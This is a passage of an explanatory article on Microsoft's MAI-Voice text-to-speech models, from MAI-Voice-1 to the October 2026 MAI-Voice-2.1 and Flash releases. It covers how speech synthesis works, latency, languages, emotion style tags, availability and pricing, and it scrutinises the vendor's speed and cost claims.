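# Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash speech models

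## How synthetic speech works, and Microsoft's voice models up to July 2026

MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash are text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own AI models, released both on 1 October 2026 along with MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which turns speech into text while the person is still talking. According to heise online's *Microsoft erweitert KI-Modellfamilie MAI um drei Audio-Modelle* (2026), the three models are for voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations and can use tools to carry out requests.

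This section explains how voice models make speech and describes the three that Microsoft released before MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash. This background helps explain why Microsoft sells two voice models rather than one.

### From text to sound

A digital recording of speech is a list of numbers called samples. At 24,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a ten-second sentence takes 240,000 samples. Generating that many one after another is slow, so many current TTS models first generate a compressed description of the sound and then convert it into a waveform.

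*Voxtral TTS* (2026), the technical report on a model from the French company Mistral, is a good place to see the steps, because Mistral published both the design and the trained model. The first component is a codec, a program that compresses audio and restores it. It cuts a recording into frames of 80 milliseconds, 12.5 to the second, and describes each frame with 37 tokens, a token being one choice from a fixed list. One of the 37 is a "semantic" token with 8,192 possible values. During training Mistral pulled these tokens towards the internal states of Whisper, a transcription model, so that they would track what the speaker is saying. The other 36 are "acoustic" tokens with 21 possible values each, and they carry how it sounds. The information per second comes to

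$$12.5 \times (\log_2 8192 + 36 \times \log_2 21) \approx 2{,}140 \text{ bits},$$

against 384,000 bits for a second of uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate. The model has about 180 times less to produce.

Generation then runs in a loop. A language model, of the same kind that writes text, receives the tokens of a voice sample between 3 and 30 seconds long, followed by the text to speak. For each new frame it picks a semantic token. A smaller network then fills in the acoustic side by a method called flow matching: it starts from 36 random numbers and moves them towards plausible values in eight steps, each of the form

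$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta t = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current set of 36 numbers and $v_t$ is the direction in which the network moves them. The network works out that direction twice, once with the language model's internal state $h$ as a guide and once with a blank in its place, and exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$v_t = 1.2\,v_\theta(x_t, t, h) - 0.2\,v_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing).$$

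The exaggeration ties the sound more closely to the text and the voice sample. The system then rounds the 36 numbers to the nearest permitted values and feeds the finished frame back to the language model as context for the next one. This repeats until the language model produces an end-of-audio token. Ten seconds of speech takes 125 frames, which the codec turns into a waveform.

A new speaker needs no new training in this scheme, because the voice is part of the input. Mistral trained the model on sets of three items: a reference clip, the transcript of a second passage, and a recording of that second passage, which the model had to reproduce. The model thus learned to continue in the voice of the reference clip. Copying a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, without retraining the model, is called voice prompting. The loop also produces frames in the order a listener hears them,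 so a service can send the start of a sentence while the model is still working on the end.

Other designs make other trades. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, the report on a competing model, sort the field into four overlapping families:

- Models that write only discrete tokens, such as VALL-E, stream easily. Rounding the sound to tokens loses fine detail, though, and the computing cost rises with the number of tokens per second.
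- Models such as F5-TTS refine a whole utterance at once. They reach high fidelity, but it is awkward to send out the beginning early.
- Hybrids plan the speech with tokens and render it with a continuous method such as flow matching. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS and Voxtral TTS both work this way.
- A more recent group predicts continuous values piece by piece with no separate tokenizer, which avoids the rounding loss but lets errors build up over long passages.

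Within a family, designers can still make a model faster in several ways. Xiang and colleagues halved the token rate of their earlier model, from 25 to 12.5 a second, which shortens the loop, but they then had to give each token more possible values to make up for the coarser timing. Using fewer refinement steps or a smaller network would also save time, but would usually reduce quality.

Microsoft has not published the design of any MAI-Voice model, so none of this can be read across with confidence. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) the inputs are a transcript, a recording of the speaker and optional annotations, and the output is single-channel audio at 24,000 samples a second. That fits the general scheme and is compatible with all four families. Microsoft's documentation for developers goes no further than "in-house speech foundation models", and Microsoft's *About MAI-Voice-1*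 adds only that the architecture is neural, lightweight and "next-generation". When Microsoft later sold a faster version, outsiders had no way to know whether the speed came from a smaller network, a shorter loop or better serving software. (Microsoft's VibeVoice-1.5B is a separate model with downloadable weights, which *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice AI systems, dates to 25 August 2025. Its published design is no guide to MAI-Voice.)

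### What a narrator needs and what a telephone agent needs

An audiobook producer has the whole text in advance, so a chapter can take five minutes to generate without affecting the listener. But over eight or ten hours, listeners notice when the voice drifts, an angry line is read flatly, or the wrong word in a sentence is stressed. The producer can also listen to the result and regenerate any bad passages.

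A telephone agent cannot prepare its speech in advance, because the text of its reply does not exist until the caller has stopped talking and another model has written it. The caller then waits in silence while the speech is computed, and hears the first take because there is no chance to redo it. A small saving per sentence also matters much more to a company that answers calls all day than to someone producing one book. Microsoft AI drew this contrast in *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), comparing a creative studio that wants maximum fidelity with a customer service centre that handles millions of calls a day.

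Vendors' latency figures often mix two kinds of delay. Model latency is the delay from the model's own computation. End-to-end latency is the whole delay that the caller of a service experiences, including network and serving time. A model with a latency of 50 milliseconds can have an end-to-end latency several times as long.

In its guide to faster speech synthesis on Azure, the company's cloud platform, Microsoft shows developers how to measure the parts. "First byte" latency runs from the start of the request to the arrival of the first piece of audio. "Finish" latency runs until all of the audio has arrived. The time to the first byte does not depend on how long the text is, whereas the finish time grows with it. Developers can take the first-byte figure at the service, which leaves the network out, or at the client, which includes it. For someone on the telephone, the best achievable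 wait is roughly

$$\text{delay before sound} \approx \text{one network round trip} + \text{first-byte latency of the service}.$$

The real wait is often longer. A new connection needs several exchanges between client and server before the first request can go out, partly to set up encryption. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, three such exchanges add 150 milliseconds before the model receives any text. Microsoft advises opening the connection while the user is still talking and then reusing it. Sudden traffic also adds delay because the service needs time to add capacity.

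Developers can also send text to the speech service piece by piece as a language model generates it, so that the voice starts before the reply is complete. In that mode, the general Azure speech service does not accept SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language), the tags that tell a TTS system which voice and style to use. The quickest way to start speech therefore rules out the usual way to request a cheerful or apologetic tone. Microsoft's guide does not discuss the MAI voices, so it is unclear whether they share the restriction. In general, though, starting speech sooner makes delivery harder to control, because a model that has received only half a sentence has less information about how it should sound.

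### MAI-Voice-1: one model for both jobs

Microsoft tried to serve both uses with its first model in the family. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025), dated 28 August 2025, introduced MAI-Voice-1 as the voice behind Copilot Daily and Podcasts, two audio features of the company's Copilot assistant. Microsoft emphasized that the model could generate a full minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. SiliconANGLE noted in *OpenAI and Microsoft debut new voice models* (2025) that Microsoft did not say which GPU it had used. GPUs on the market differ enough in speed for this omission to matter.

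If the figure is accurate, a ten-hour audiobook needs less than ten minutes of one chip's time. But the figure measures throughput, which is a poor guide to how long a caller waits for speech to begin. A system that produces a minute of audio in 0.9 seconds could release the first syllable after 50 milliseconds or release nothing until the end, and both would fit Microsoft's statement. In *About MAI-Voice-1*, Microsoft also claims a latency below 100 milliseconds for interactive use, but doesn't state whether that includes network delay or at what point the measurement ends.

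On 2 April 2026, after outside developers had waited seven months, Microsoft opened MAI-Voice-1 to customers of Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, at $22 per million characters of text (Suleyman, 2026, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*). *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) presented it and a transcription model as a pair for voice agents, a combination that Microsoft would rebuild in October.

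The first version, MAI-Voice-1, spoke only English, though Microsoft AI promised in its *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) to expand to more than ten languages "soon". Microsoft's documentation lists six ready-made voices, all American. Developers could set an emotion for each turn or sentence through SSML, and those with Microsoft's approval could copy a consenting speaker's voice from a short clip. The 2025 announcement described scenes with several speakers, and its demonstrations included a child bargaining with a pirate, but Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1* entry in the developers' catalogue offers single-speaker speech, with support for several speakers to follow.

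### MAI-Voice-2: quality first

Two months later, on 2 June, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a successor that speaks 15 languages instead of one. It covers 18 locales (a locale is a language as spoken in one place), with two varieties each of English, Spanish and Portuguese, such as Mexican and European Spanish, and one of each other language. The price stayed at $22 per million characters, so a novel of half a million characters costs $11 to read aloud. In Microsoft's own side-by-side tests, listeners preferred the new model to the old one 72% of the time.

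Emotion control became finer. A developer picks a voice by name, such as the American voice Harper, and wraps a sentence in a tag that specifies a style and, optionally, a number for its strength. The styles range from joyful and relieved to jealous, embarrassed and whispering, but their availability depends on the voice. In Microsoft's June documentation, the German voice Klaus has 18 styles and Harper has 14, while three other American voices and all the Hungarian and Romanian voices have none. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim in the launch post that it had extended the model to 15 languages with the same naturalness and expressiveness as English. A voice without styles can still read expressively, because the model adapts its tone to the text by itself, but a developer cannot use a tag to request an apologetic tone in Romanian.

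Voice prompting now worked in every supported language. The recommended sample was 5 to 60 seconds of audio, though Microsoft's documentation gave 10 to 120 seconds for the same feature. Customers still had to apply for access and provide the speaker's recorded consent. With voice prompting, a company could give its products their own voice without paying to train and maintain a separate model.

MAI-Voice-2 could also switch languages mid-sentence for some pairs. Microsoft AI named Hindi–English and Spanish–English, and published a sample that is half in English and half in Hindi. Many people in India and the United States talk like this, but it is difficult for a TTS system to reproduce because the sounds and rhythm have to change from one word to the next while the voice stays recognisably the same. The only evidence for how well it worked is Microsoft's mention of internal testing, for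 which it gave no figures.

Microsoft had offered MAI-Voice-1 for real-time use, but it put less emphasis on speed with MAI-Voice-2. The launch post gave no speed figure, and the model card stated under "out of scope" that the model "prioritizes naturalness and expressivity over latency-critical scenarios". Yet the same card lists virtual assistants and automated call-centre systems among the model's key uses, and these are among the speech applications most sensitive to delay. Microsoft may have meant the fixed messages that call centres can generate beforehand. It is at least as likely that it carried the list over from the previous card, which has most of the same entries.

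The launch post also said that Microsoft was working to add MAI-Voice-2 to Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its platform for building call-centre agents. The platform handles live phone calls, which require a capability that the model card had ruled out.

### MAI-Voice-2-Flash: speed and volume

Microsoft responded with a second model, MAI-Voice-2-Flash, which it first showed at its Build conference and released as a public preview on 23 July 2026. Microsoft AI described it as twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2 and 32% cheaper, at $15 per million characters instead of $22. At that price, the half-million-character novel costs $7.50. The speed claim is harder to check because Microsoft gave no time in milliseconds for either model and did not say whether it had compared the delay before the first sound or the time to finish a whole clip. For a telephone agent, only the delay before the first sound would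 matter much.

Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* catalogue entry lists the same 15 languages and 18 locales as the more expensive MAI-Voice-2, the same voice prompting from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, and control over emotion turn by turn. Microsoft changed the recommended uses, adding call-centre agents and dropping games and films, marketing, and authors who read their own work. The entry also omits long-form narration and scenes with several speakers, both selling points of MAI-Voice-2, though this does not prove that Flash does them badly. Microsoft published no comparison of the two models' quality in July. It said only that Flash kept the "natural prosody and high acoustic quality" of the larger model (prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech).

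By 23 July, Flash powered Dynamics 365 Contact Center, according to Microsoft AI. The product's customers include T-Mobile and EasyJet, but Microsoft did not say how many of those companies' calls, if any, used Flash. Microsoft also built Flash into Azure Voice Live, a service for developers who want to create a voice agent without connecting the parts themselves.

Microsoft said that deploying Flash reduced GPU costs by "up to 89%", but it did not name the system that Flash had replaced. In the same post, it said that its image model in PowerPoint saved up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Some readers assumed that the voice figure was also a comparison with OpenAI, and Shopifreaks' *Microsoft launches two in-house AI models* (2026) described the 89% in its headline as a saving "versus OpenAI". That may be true, since Microsoft was moving its products from outside models to its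 own at the time, but the announcement does not support it.

MAI-Voice-2 is a less likely baseline for the 89% saving. If "twice as fast" means half the computing time, switching from MAI-Voice-2 to Flash would save only around 50% on the same hardware. An older or outside system fits better. The figure is also a best case ("up to" 89%), and the typical saving is not stated. It applies to Microsoft's spending on chips, whereas a developer who moved from MAI-Voice-2 to Flash saved 32% at list prices.

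The deployment is still better evidence than a demonstration would have been, because Microsoft runs the contact-centre platform and pays for the chips, so it had good reason to pick a voice that was fast and cheap enough for live calls. Microsoft published nothing at the time on whether callers liked the voice better.

Microsoft had one current voice model in April and two by the end of July, a $22 model for work where the sound of the voice matters most and a $15 model for conversation. The October release kept both prices and roles. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1* product page recommends the standard model where "fidelity matters more than speed" and the Flash model for "latency-sensitive use cases". The July announcement gave no model latencies, but this page lists about 550 milliseconds for MAI-Voice-2.1 and about 45 for MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash.

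## MAI-Voice-2.1: 23 languages and one voice across them

Both October models speak 23 languages, eight more than MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash. Microsoft AI's product page lists 20 of them: English, German, Dutch, Danish, Norwegian, Swedish, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Romanian, Czech, Polish, Russian, Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The page also has audio samples in three unlisted languages, Chinese, Italian and Korean, which brings the total to 23.

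### Languages and locales

The eight additions are Czech, Danish, Finnish, Indonesian, Norwegian, Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese. Microsoft has not explained the choice, but it looks commercial. Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish together have fewer than 30 million native speakers, while Japanese, Arabic, Bengali and Urdu each have more than 100 million speakers and are still missing. A company with callers in Tokyo or Cairo therefore needs a different TTS model. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* lists 60 languages for the company's new transcription model, so an agent built from the October models could understand at least 37 languages that it cannot speak.

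Some developers may have expected Japanese and Arabic, because Microsoft's own pages gave conflicting lists of the languages MAI-Voice-2 could speak. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2* (2026), the model's entry in the Foundry catalogue, includes Japanese. Ganguly's *Build Multilingual TTS with MAI-Voice-2-Preview*, a sample program for developers, lists Arabic, Japanese, Indonesian and Vietnamese but omits Dutch, Turkish, Romanian and Hungarian. Microsoft AI's model card lists the second four and omits the first four. The card is more reliable because it matches the ready-made voices that Microsoft published in June, which covered 18 locales with 46 voices, none of them for the four languages the card omits. Going by the card, Indonesian and Vietnamese are new in October, and Microsoft has not dropped any languages.

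Microsoft counts locales separately from languages, so Brazilian and European Portuguese are one language but two locales. The October figure of 26 locales comes from 李's launch report, *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That total fits if Microsoft kept MAI-Voice-2's 18 locales and added one for each of the eight new languages. This breakdown is an inference, since Microsoft's product page does not list the locales.

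The table shows what Microsoft had documented for the 15 older languages in June.

| Language | Locales | Ready-made voices | Voices that accept style tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Mainland China (Mandarin) | 3 | 3 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | 2 | 1 |
| English | United States, Australia | 7 | 4 |
| French | France | 2 | 2 |
| German | Germany | 2 | 2 |
| Hindi | India | 4 | 4 |
| Hungarian | Hungary | 4 | 0 |
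| Italian | Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Korean | South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese | Brazil, Portugal | 5 | 5 |
| Romanian | Romania | 4 | 0 |
| Russian | Russia | 2 | 2 |
| Spanish | Spain, Mexico | 3 | 3 |
| Thai | Thailand | 2 | 2 |
| Turkish | Turkey | 2 | 2 |

The June list lacks some varieties of the languages it covers, namely British and Indian English, Canadian French and Cantonese. If the October models kept the same English locales, a British bank has to choose between an American and an Australian voice, or supply a recording of a British speaker for the model to copy.

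### One voice in every language

The main new feature is that a single voice can speak all of these languages. 李 reports that Microsoft emphasizes that a voice stays consistent across languages while taking on a more natural local accent in each. So Harper, an American voice, should sound like the same woman in German as in English, but without an American accent.

In June, most developers would have switched voices to handle several languages. Ganguly's sample program generates a greeting in four languages, each with a different voice: Harper for English, Valeria for Spanish, Soleil for French and Klaus for German. A caller who switched from English to German would have heard the voice change from a woman's to a man's.

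The idea partly predates October, though. Microsoft AI had offered voice prompting in every supported language since June, and the launch blurb in Product Hunt's *Microsoft MAI-Voice-2* advertised "consistent voice identity across 15 languages". The October release seems to add the local accent, and perhaps the use of ready-made voices such as Harper outside their home language. Microsoft has not published a comparison showing how much changed.

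The feature is difficult because a TTS model learns a speaker's timbre and accent together. Timbre is the quality that lets people recognize a friend's voice from one word. It depends largely on the speaker's body, including the vocal folds and the shape of the throat and mouth. Accent is a set of habits, such as how the speaker pronounces an "r", how long the vowels last and which syllables the speaker stresses. A bilingual person can change these habits while keeping much the same timbre. But most people record in only one language, so a given timbre nearly always comes with a single accent in the training data, which gives the model little evidence for separating the two.

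Mistral's Voxtral TTS, which learned to continue in the voice of a reference clip, illustrates how this happens. If the clip and the passage to be spoken are both in English, the model can do well by copying everything about the clip, including an American "r". To produce German speech from an English clip, it has to keep some features of the clip and discard others, but it wasn't trained to tell them apart.

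A model that copies too much of a voice makes Harper speak German with a strong American accent, while one that copies too little produces good German in someone else's voice. Pitch makes this balance harder. Melody is part of what makes a voice recognizable, but in Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese the pitch of a syllable can change which word it is. The model therefore cannot carry an English speaker's melody into those languages without altering the meaning.

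Developers of TTS models can separate timbre from accent in several ways. They can train on bilingual speakers, who provide examples of one timbre with two accents, although such recordings are scarcer. They can give the model the language as a separate input, so that it takes pronunciation from the language label and timbre from the voice sample. They can also penalize the model during training whenever a second network can predict the speaker's language from the model's internal description of the voice, so that the description carries less information about accent. Microsoft has not said whether it uses any of these methods.

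Success is also hard to measure because there is usually no correct recording to compare with. If the person behind a voice does not speak Finnish, nobody can record how that person would sound as a native Finn. Testers can ask Finns whether the accent sounds local, and ask other listeners whether the English and Finnish clips come from the same person. The listening tests on Microsoft's product page address neither question. One compares MAI-Voice-2.1 with its predecessor, and the other compares synthetic speech with human recordings. The page demonstrates the feature with only one voice, Harper. A developer should therefore test the voice and languages a product needs.

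The demonstration also uses the standard model, and 李 describes the feature as part of MAI-Voice-2.1 without mentioning Flash. Flash supports the same 23 languages and may well have the same ability, but this needs checking because a telephone agent that switches languages during a call is more likely to run on Flash.

If the feature works as described, it saves developers a lot of setup. A company that serves customers in ten languages would otherwise have to audition and configure ten voices, then try to make them sound like one brand. With a custom voice, it needs a recording and consent from only one speaker, rather than as many as ten. A caller who switches languages mid-conversation also keeps hearing the same voice. The company still needs native speakers to check names, numbers and product terms in each language, because the voice can mispronounce them.

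A voice also has to stay the same in recordings that last for hours. According to its catalogue entry, MAI-Voice-2 split long texts into chunks and carried context from each chunk to the next. In a short description accompanying Microsoft AI's launch post, *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026), Microsoft says that MAI-Voice-2.1's speech "holds up across long generations". It does not say there how long these can be, or whether the voice can change language during them.

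### Asking for an emotion

Developers control emotion by marking up the text with SSML. The example below follows the format in the June documentation from Microsoft, which covers MAI-Voice-2:

```xml
<voice name="en-US-Harper:MAI-Voice-2">
  <mstts:express-as style="regretful" styledegree="1.2">
    I'm sorry, your parcel is still at the depot.
  </mstts:express-as>
  It should reach you on Friday.
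</voice>
```

The name on the first line combines the locale, the voice and the model. On the second line, `style` sets the emotion and `styledegree` sets its strength. The regretful tone applies only to the apology, and the model bases the tone of the sentence about Friday on the text. A complete request wraps all this in an outer tag that sets the language, and the service returns an audio file.

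For the October models, the part after the colon presumably changes to the new model's name, as it did between MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Voice-2. Developers should take style names from Microsoft's table of voices and not from its sample code, which uses "happiness" for a Harper style that the table calls "happy". The noun may be left over from MAI-Voice-1, whose samples use "excitement". Under the general rules for Azure voices in Microsoft's *Customize voice and sound with SSML*, the service ignores a style tag it does not recognize and reads the sentence in a neutral tone. The same rules let a style's strength run from 0.01 to 2, with 1 as the default, so the 1.2 in the example makes the regret slightly stronger than usual. Microsoft's page on the MAI voices gives no separate rules for unrecognized styles or for strength.

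The table of voices also shows that a style available in one language may not exist in another. Of the 46 voices, 34 accept style tags:

- Eighteen voices have the same 18 styles. Fifteen are moods: happy, joyful, excited, hopeful, relieved, determined, surprised, confused, embarrassed, regretful, sad, fearful, jealous, angry and disgusted. The other three are shouting, whispering and a soft voice.
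- Eight voices have between 10 and 14 of those styles. Harper is one of them and lacks disgusted, fearful, jealous and surprised.
- Another eight have a different set of 13: adventurous, caring, cheerful, curious, disappointed, empathy, encouraging, excited, friendly, nostalgic, reflective, sad and serious. They include all the Russian, Thai and Turkish voices and the only voice for European Spanish.

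Only "excited" and "sad" work with all 34 voices that support styles. An agent that apologizes in German can use "regretful", but in Turkish it needs a substitute such as "empathy" or "caring". A developer working in several languages therefore needs a separate list of styles for each voice, plus a plan for the 12 voices that have none.

Microsoft AI confirms emotion control for both October models, but its product page does not list the available styles. The samples there include a whispered line in Chinese from Mei, an angry one in Italian from Luca and a joyful one in Korean from Haena. Mei and Luca had those styles in June. The June table lists the Korean voices as Hana and Junho, so Haena may be a new voice or a new spelling of Hana. None of these samples uses any of the eight added languages, so it is unclear whether developers can request, for instance, a regretful tone in Polish.

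This question matters more now that one voice can speak several languages. In June, styles were tied to particular voices, and each ready-made voice was tied to a locale. If Harper can now use its 14 styles in Romanian, developers can work around the lack of styles in the Romanian voices. If the styles work only in English, a company using another language must choose between keeping its voice and controlling the tone. Styles might also transfer badly even where the model accepts them, because speakers of different languages do not express regret or excitement with the same pitch and rhythm.

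### Where the models are available

People can test how MAI-Voice-2.1 sounds on Microsoft's product page, in a text box that takes up to 800 characters. The box is part of MAI Labs, which Microsoft describes as a limited preview of new and experimental models, and it isn't suitable for building a product.

Developers reached the previous model, MAI-Voice-2, through Azure Speech, using either Microsoft's software development kit or direct web requests. It was available worldwide, but Microsoft AI served it from only three regions: the eastern United States, central Sweden and Southeast Asia. Requests from São Paulo or Johannesburg had to travel to one of these regions and back, which adds network delay. Microsoft's product page lists developer prices for both October models but doesn't name the service or the regions. Developers will probably reach them through Azure Speech too, but the regions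 are worth checking before planning a live agent.

The formal status of the October models is also unclear. All the earlier MAI voices were in public preview. Microsoft applied that label to the whole family in June and repeated it in the July catalogue entry for MAI-Voice-2-Flash. Skipping the preview stage would be unusual for an update in the same family, but neither the product page nor 李's account settles the question.

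Microsoft offers no service-level agreement for the preview. In such a contract, a cloud company promises, for example, that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, usually with a partial refund if it falls short. Microsoft also advises against using the preview for production work and warns that some features may be missing or limited.

Microsoft was less cautious with its own products, adding MAI-Voice-2-Flash to Dynamics 365 Contact Center in July while the catalogue still listed the model as a preview. Microsoft controls both the model and the product, so it can fix faults or switch to another voice. An outside developer has to arrange a backup, such as an older Azure voice with a service guarantee.

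Models in preview can also change. Ganguly warns that the style and rhythm of MAI-Voice-2's speech may vary between runs and after updates, so an audiobook chapter re-recorded months later may no longer match the rest. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, will stop accepting requests for Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2-Flash after 31 December 2026, little more than five months after its release. Developers who use the model through OpenRouter will need to move to another one by then and test their voices again, though the date does not necessarily apply on Azure.

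## How MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash differs: speed, price and use

The two October models share most features but differ in delay, price and intended use. The table combines the specifications on Microsoft AI's product page with the uses suggested in OpenRouter's *Best Text-to-Speech Models*, a list of the 25 speech models used most on that marketplace.

| | MAI-Voice-2.1 | MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
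| Model latency | about 550 ms | about 45 ms |
| Price per million characters | $22 | $15 |
| Languages | 23 | 23 |
| Emotion control | yes | yes |
| Voice prompting | yes | yes |
| Suggested uses | audiobooks, podcasts, lectures, narration, brand audio | voice agents, assistants, call centres |

On OpenRouter, a developer switches from MAI-Voice-2.1 to the faster model by adding "-Flash" to the requested voice, as in "en-US-Harper:MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash". With either model, the voices Harper and Grant accept four styles (agent, customer call centre, educational and narrator). Many voices for other locales add moods such as happy, sad and whispering. The locale in the voice's name also sets the language on OpenRouter, so a developer cannot simply send German text to the American Harper and expect the cross-language feature to work.

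### What the latency figures cover

A caller would notice the difference of about half a second between the two models. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article about competing voice systems, notes that real-time conversation benefits from a latency below 500 milliseconds. That limit covers the whole reply, including the time an agent takes to work out what to say. MAI-Voice-2.1 would exceed it on its own, while Flash would use 9% of it. Microsoft still advertises "low latency" for the standard model.

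Microsoft AI labels both figures as model inference, so they leave out the network. It does not state which chip it used, how long the test text was, how many requests the chip was handling, or whether timing stopped at the first sound or at the end of the clip. NVIDIA's *What text-to-speech models have the lowest time-to-first-byte latency* (2026) gives more detail about the company's Magpie model, which takes 78 milliseconds to deliver its first playable audio on an A100 chip handling one request at a time. Flash's figure of 45 milliseconds is lower, but only a test under the same conditions could show whether Flash is faster.

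Press accounts of the launch add that Flash makes up to 45 seconds of audio at an end-to-end latency of about 150 milliseconds. Microsoft's product page does not include this figure, and the wording has two possible meanings. The 150 milliseconds may run only to the first sound, with 45 for the model and about 105 for the network and serving. If they cover the whole clip, the speed is

$$\frac{45 \text{ s}}{0.15 \text{ s}} = 300 \text{ times real time}.$$

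For comparison, the minute of audio per second that Suleyman claimed for MAI-Voice-1 is 60 times real time.

The mention of 45 seconds favours the whole-clip reading, because a clip's length should not affect the time to its first sound. But that reading requires a very fast connection if the audio is uncompressed. Forty-five seconds of 16-bit speech at 24,000 samples a second is about 17 million bits, so sending it in 150 milliseconds takes at least 115 million bits a second, even if the model generates it instantly. Compression would reduce the required speed several times.

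At 12.5 frames a second, the rate of Mistral's Voxtral TTS, 45 seconds of speech takes about 560 frames, which would leave Flash 0.27 milliseconds for each. Language models that produce frames one after another typically need longer, so Flash would probably have to generate many at once.

The first-sound reading is therefore more likely, and 45 seconds may be the longest clip Microsoft tested. A telephone caller would hardly notice the difference, because once the voice has started, the model only has to stay ahead of playback.

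李 also reports that, according to Microsoft, Flash's inference speed is up 55%, but gives no baseline. If this refers to latency, the baseline can't be MAI-Voice-2.1, because Flash's 45 milliseconds is 92% lower than that model's 550. A more natural baseline is July's MAI-Voice-2-Flash. Its latency would then have been about 70 milliseconds if the new model runs at 1.55 times the speed, or 100 milliseconds if latency fell by 55%. Microsoft gave no latency figure in July to check either number against.

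The 55% could also describe throughput, which would make MAI-Voice-2.1 a possible baseline. One model can start producing speech twelve times sooner than another and still finish a long passage only 1.55 times as fast.

### Delays measured by outsiders

OpenRouter sells access to both October models but lists no delays for them. For their predecessors, OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* (2026) gives the median time before playback can start as 1.06 seconds for MAI-Voice-2 and 0.88 seconds for MAI-Voice-2-Flash. MAI-Voice-2-Flash thus took only 17% less time to start, although Microsoft AI had advertised it as twice as fast.

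These numbers are compatible if most of the wait came from outside the model. Suppose that both models had the same fixed delay $f$ for the network and serving, and that Flash needed half of MAI-Voice-2's computing time $m$:

$$f + m = 1.06 \text{ s}, \qquad f + \tfrac{m}{2} = 0.88 \text{ s}.$$

This gives $m = 0.36$ and $f = 0.70$ seconds, so about two-thirds of the wait for MAI-Voice-2 would have come from outside the model. The split is rough, because customers may have sent the two models texts of different lengths or sent them from different places.

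If the same 0.7 seconds applies to the October models, and Microsoft's latency figures measure the time to the first sound, a customer would wait about 1.25 seconds for MAI-Voice-2.1 and 0.75 seconds for Flash. Flash would save half a second, but it would be 1.7 times as fast rather than twelve times. A developer who connects directly to Azure from a nearby server should get shorter delays, because a marketplace adds an extra stop.

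Syftly's *Lowest latency text-to-speech API*, a comparison site using data from June 2026, lists times to first audio of 188 milliseconds for Cartesia's Sonic models, 264 for ElevenLabs and 313 for Deepgram's Aura-2. Microsoft claims an end-to-end latency of 150 milliseconds for Flash, which would make it faster than all three competitors, but the tests may have used different networks and texts.

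Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses measures that could settle whether Flash delivers a whole 45-second clip in 150 milliseconds. Its *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* reports time to first audio separately from throughput. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines throughput as the number of characters in the text divided by the time taken to generate and receive the clip. English speech runs at roughly 15 characters a second, so a 45-second clip has about 675 characters. If Flash delivers the whole clip in 150 milliseconds, its throughput should be around 4,500 characters a second.

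### Cheaper than what?

At list prices, Flash costs $7 less per million characters than MAI-Voice-2.1, or 32% less. An hour of continuous speech is about 54,000 characters, which costs $1.19 with the standard model and $0.81 with Flash. The producer of a ten-hour audiobook would save less than $4 by choosing Flash, too little to justify a worse reading. A call centre whose agents speak for 10,000 hours a month would save about $3,800 a month.

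Microsoft also describes Flash as about 60% cheaper than "comparable models", according to 李, who names none of them. The two percentages can both be correct because they have different baselines. For $15 to be a saving of 60%, the comparable models must cost an average of

$$\frac{\$15}{1 - 0.6} = \$37.50$$

per million characters. The prices that Syftly listed in June show how much the result depends on which models Microsoft chose.

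| Model | Price per million characters | Flash in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 and Eleven v3 | $100 | 85% cheaper |
| MiniMax Speech 2.5 Turbo | $78 | 81% cheaper |
| Cartesia Sonic 3 and 3.5 | $39* | 62% cheaper |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | $30 | 50% cheaper |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | $15* | same price |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $12* | 25% dearer |

The asterisks mark companies that charge by tokens or credits. Syftly warns that their listed prices understate the real cost, so Flash's price may compare better with theirs than the table shows.

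Flash is 57% below the $34.50 median of the six prices, so "about 60%" is reasonable as a comparison with the middle of this group, though a comparison with Cartesia alone would give nearly the same number. Microsoft may also have meant computing costs instead of prices, as it did with its 89% claim in July. Developers choosing a model now can also consider two newer rivals listed on OpenRouter, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Lite TTS and ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 Turbo, both built mainly for speed.

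### How developers make speech models faster

Developers of text-to-speech models have several ways to make a model faster, and most can affect how the speech sounds. Microsoft has not said which it used for Flash.

One is distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network needs less computing to produce speech, but it tends to lose the rarer things the larger one learned, such as unusual names or subtle moods.

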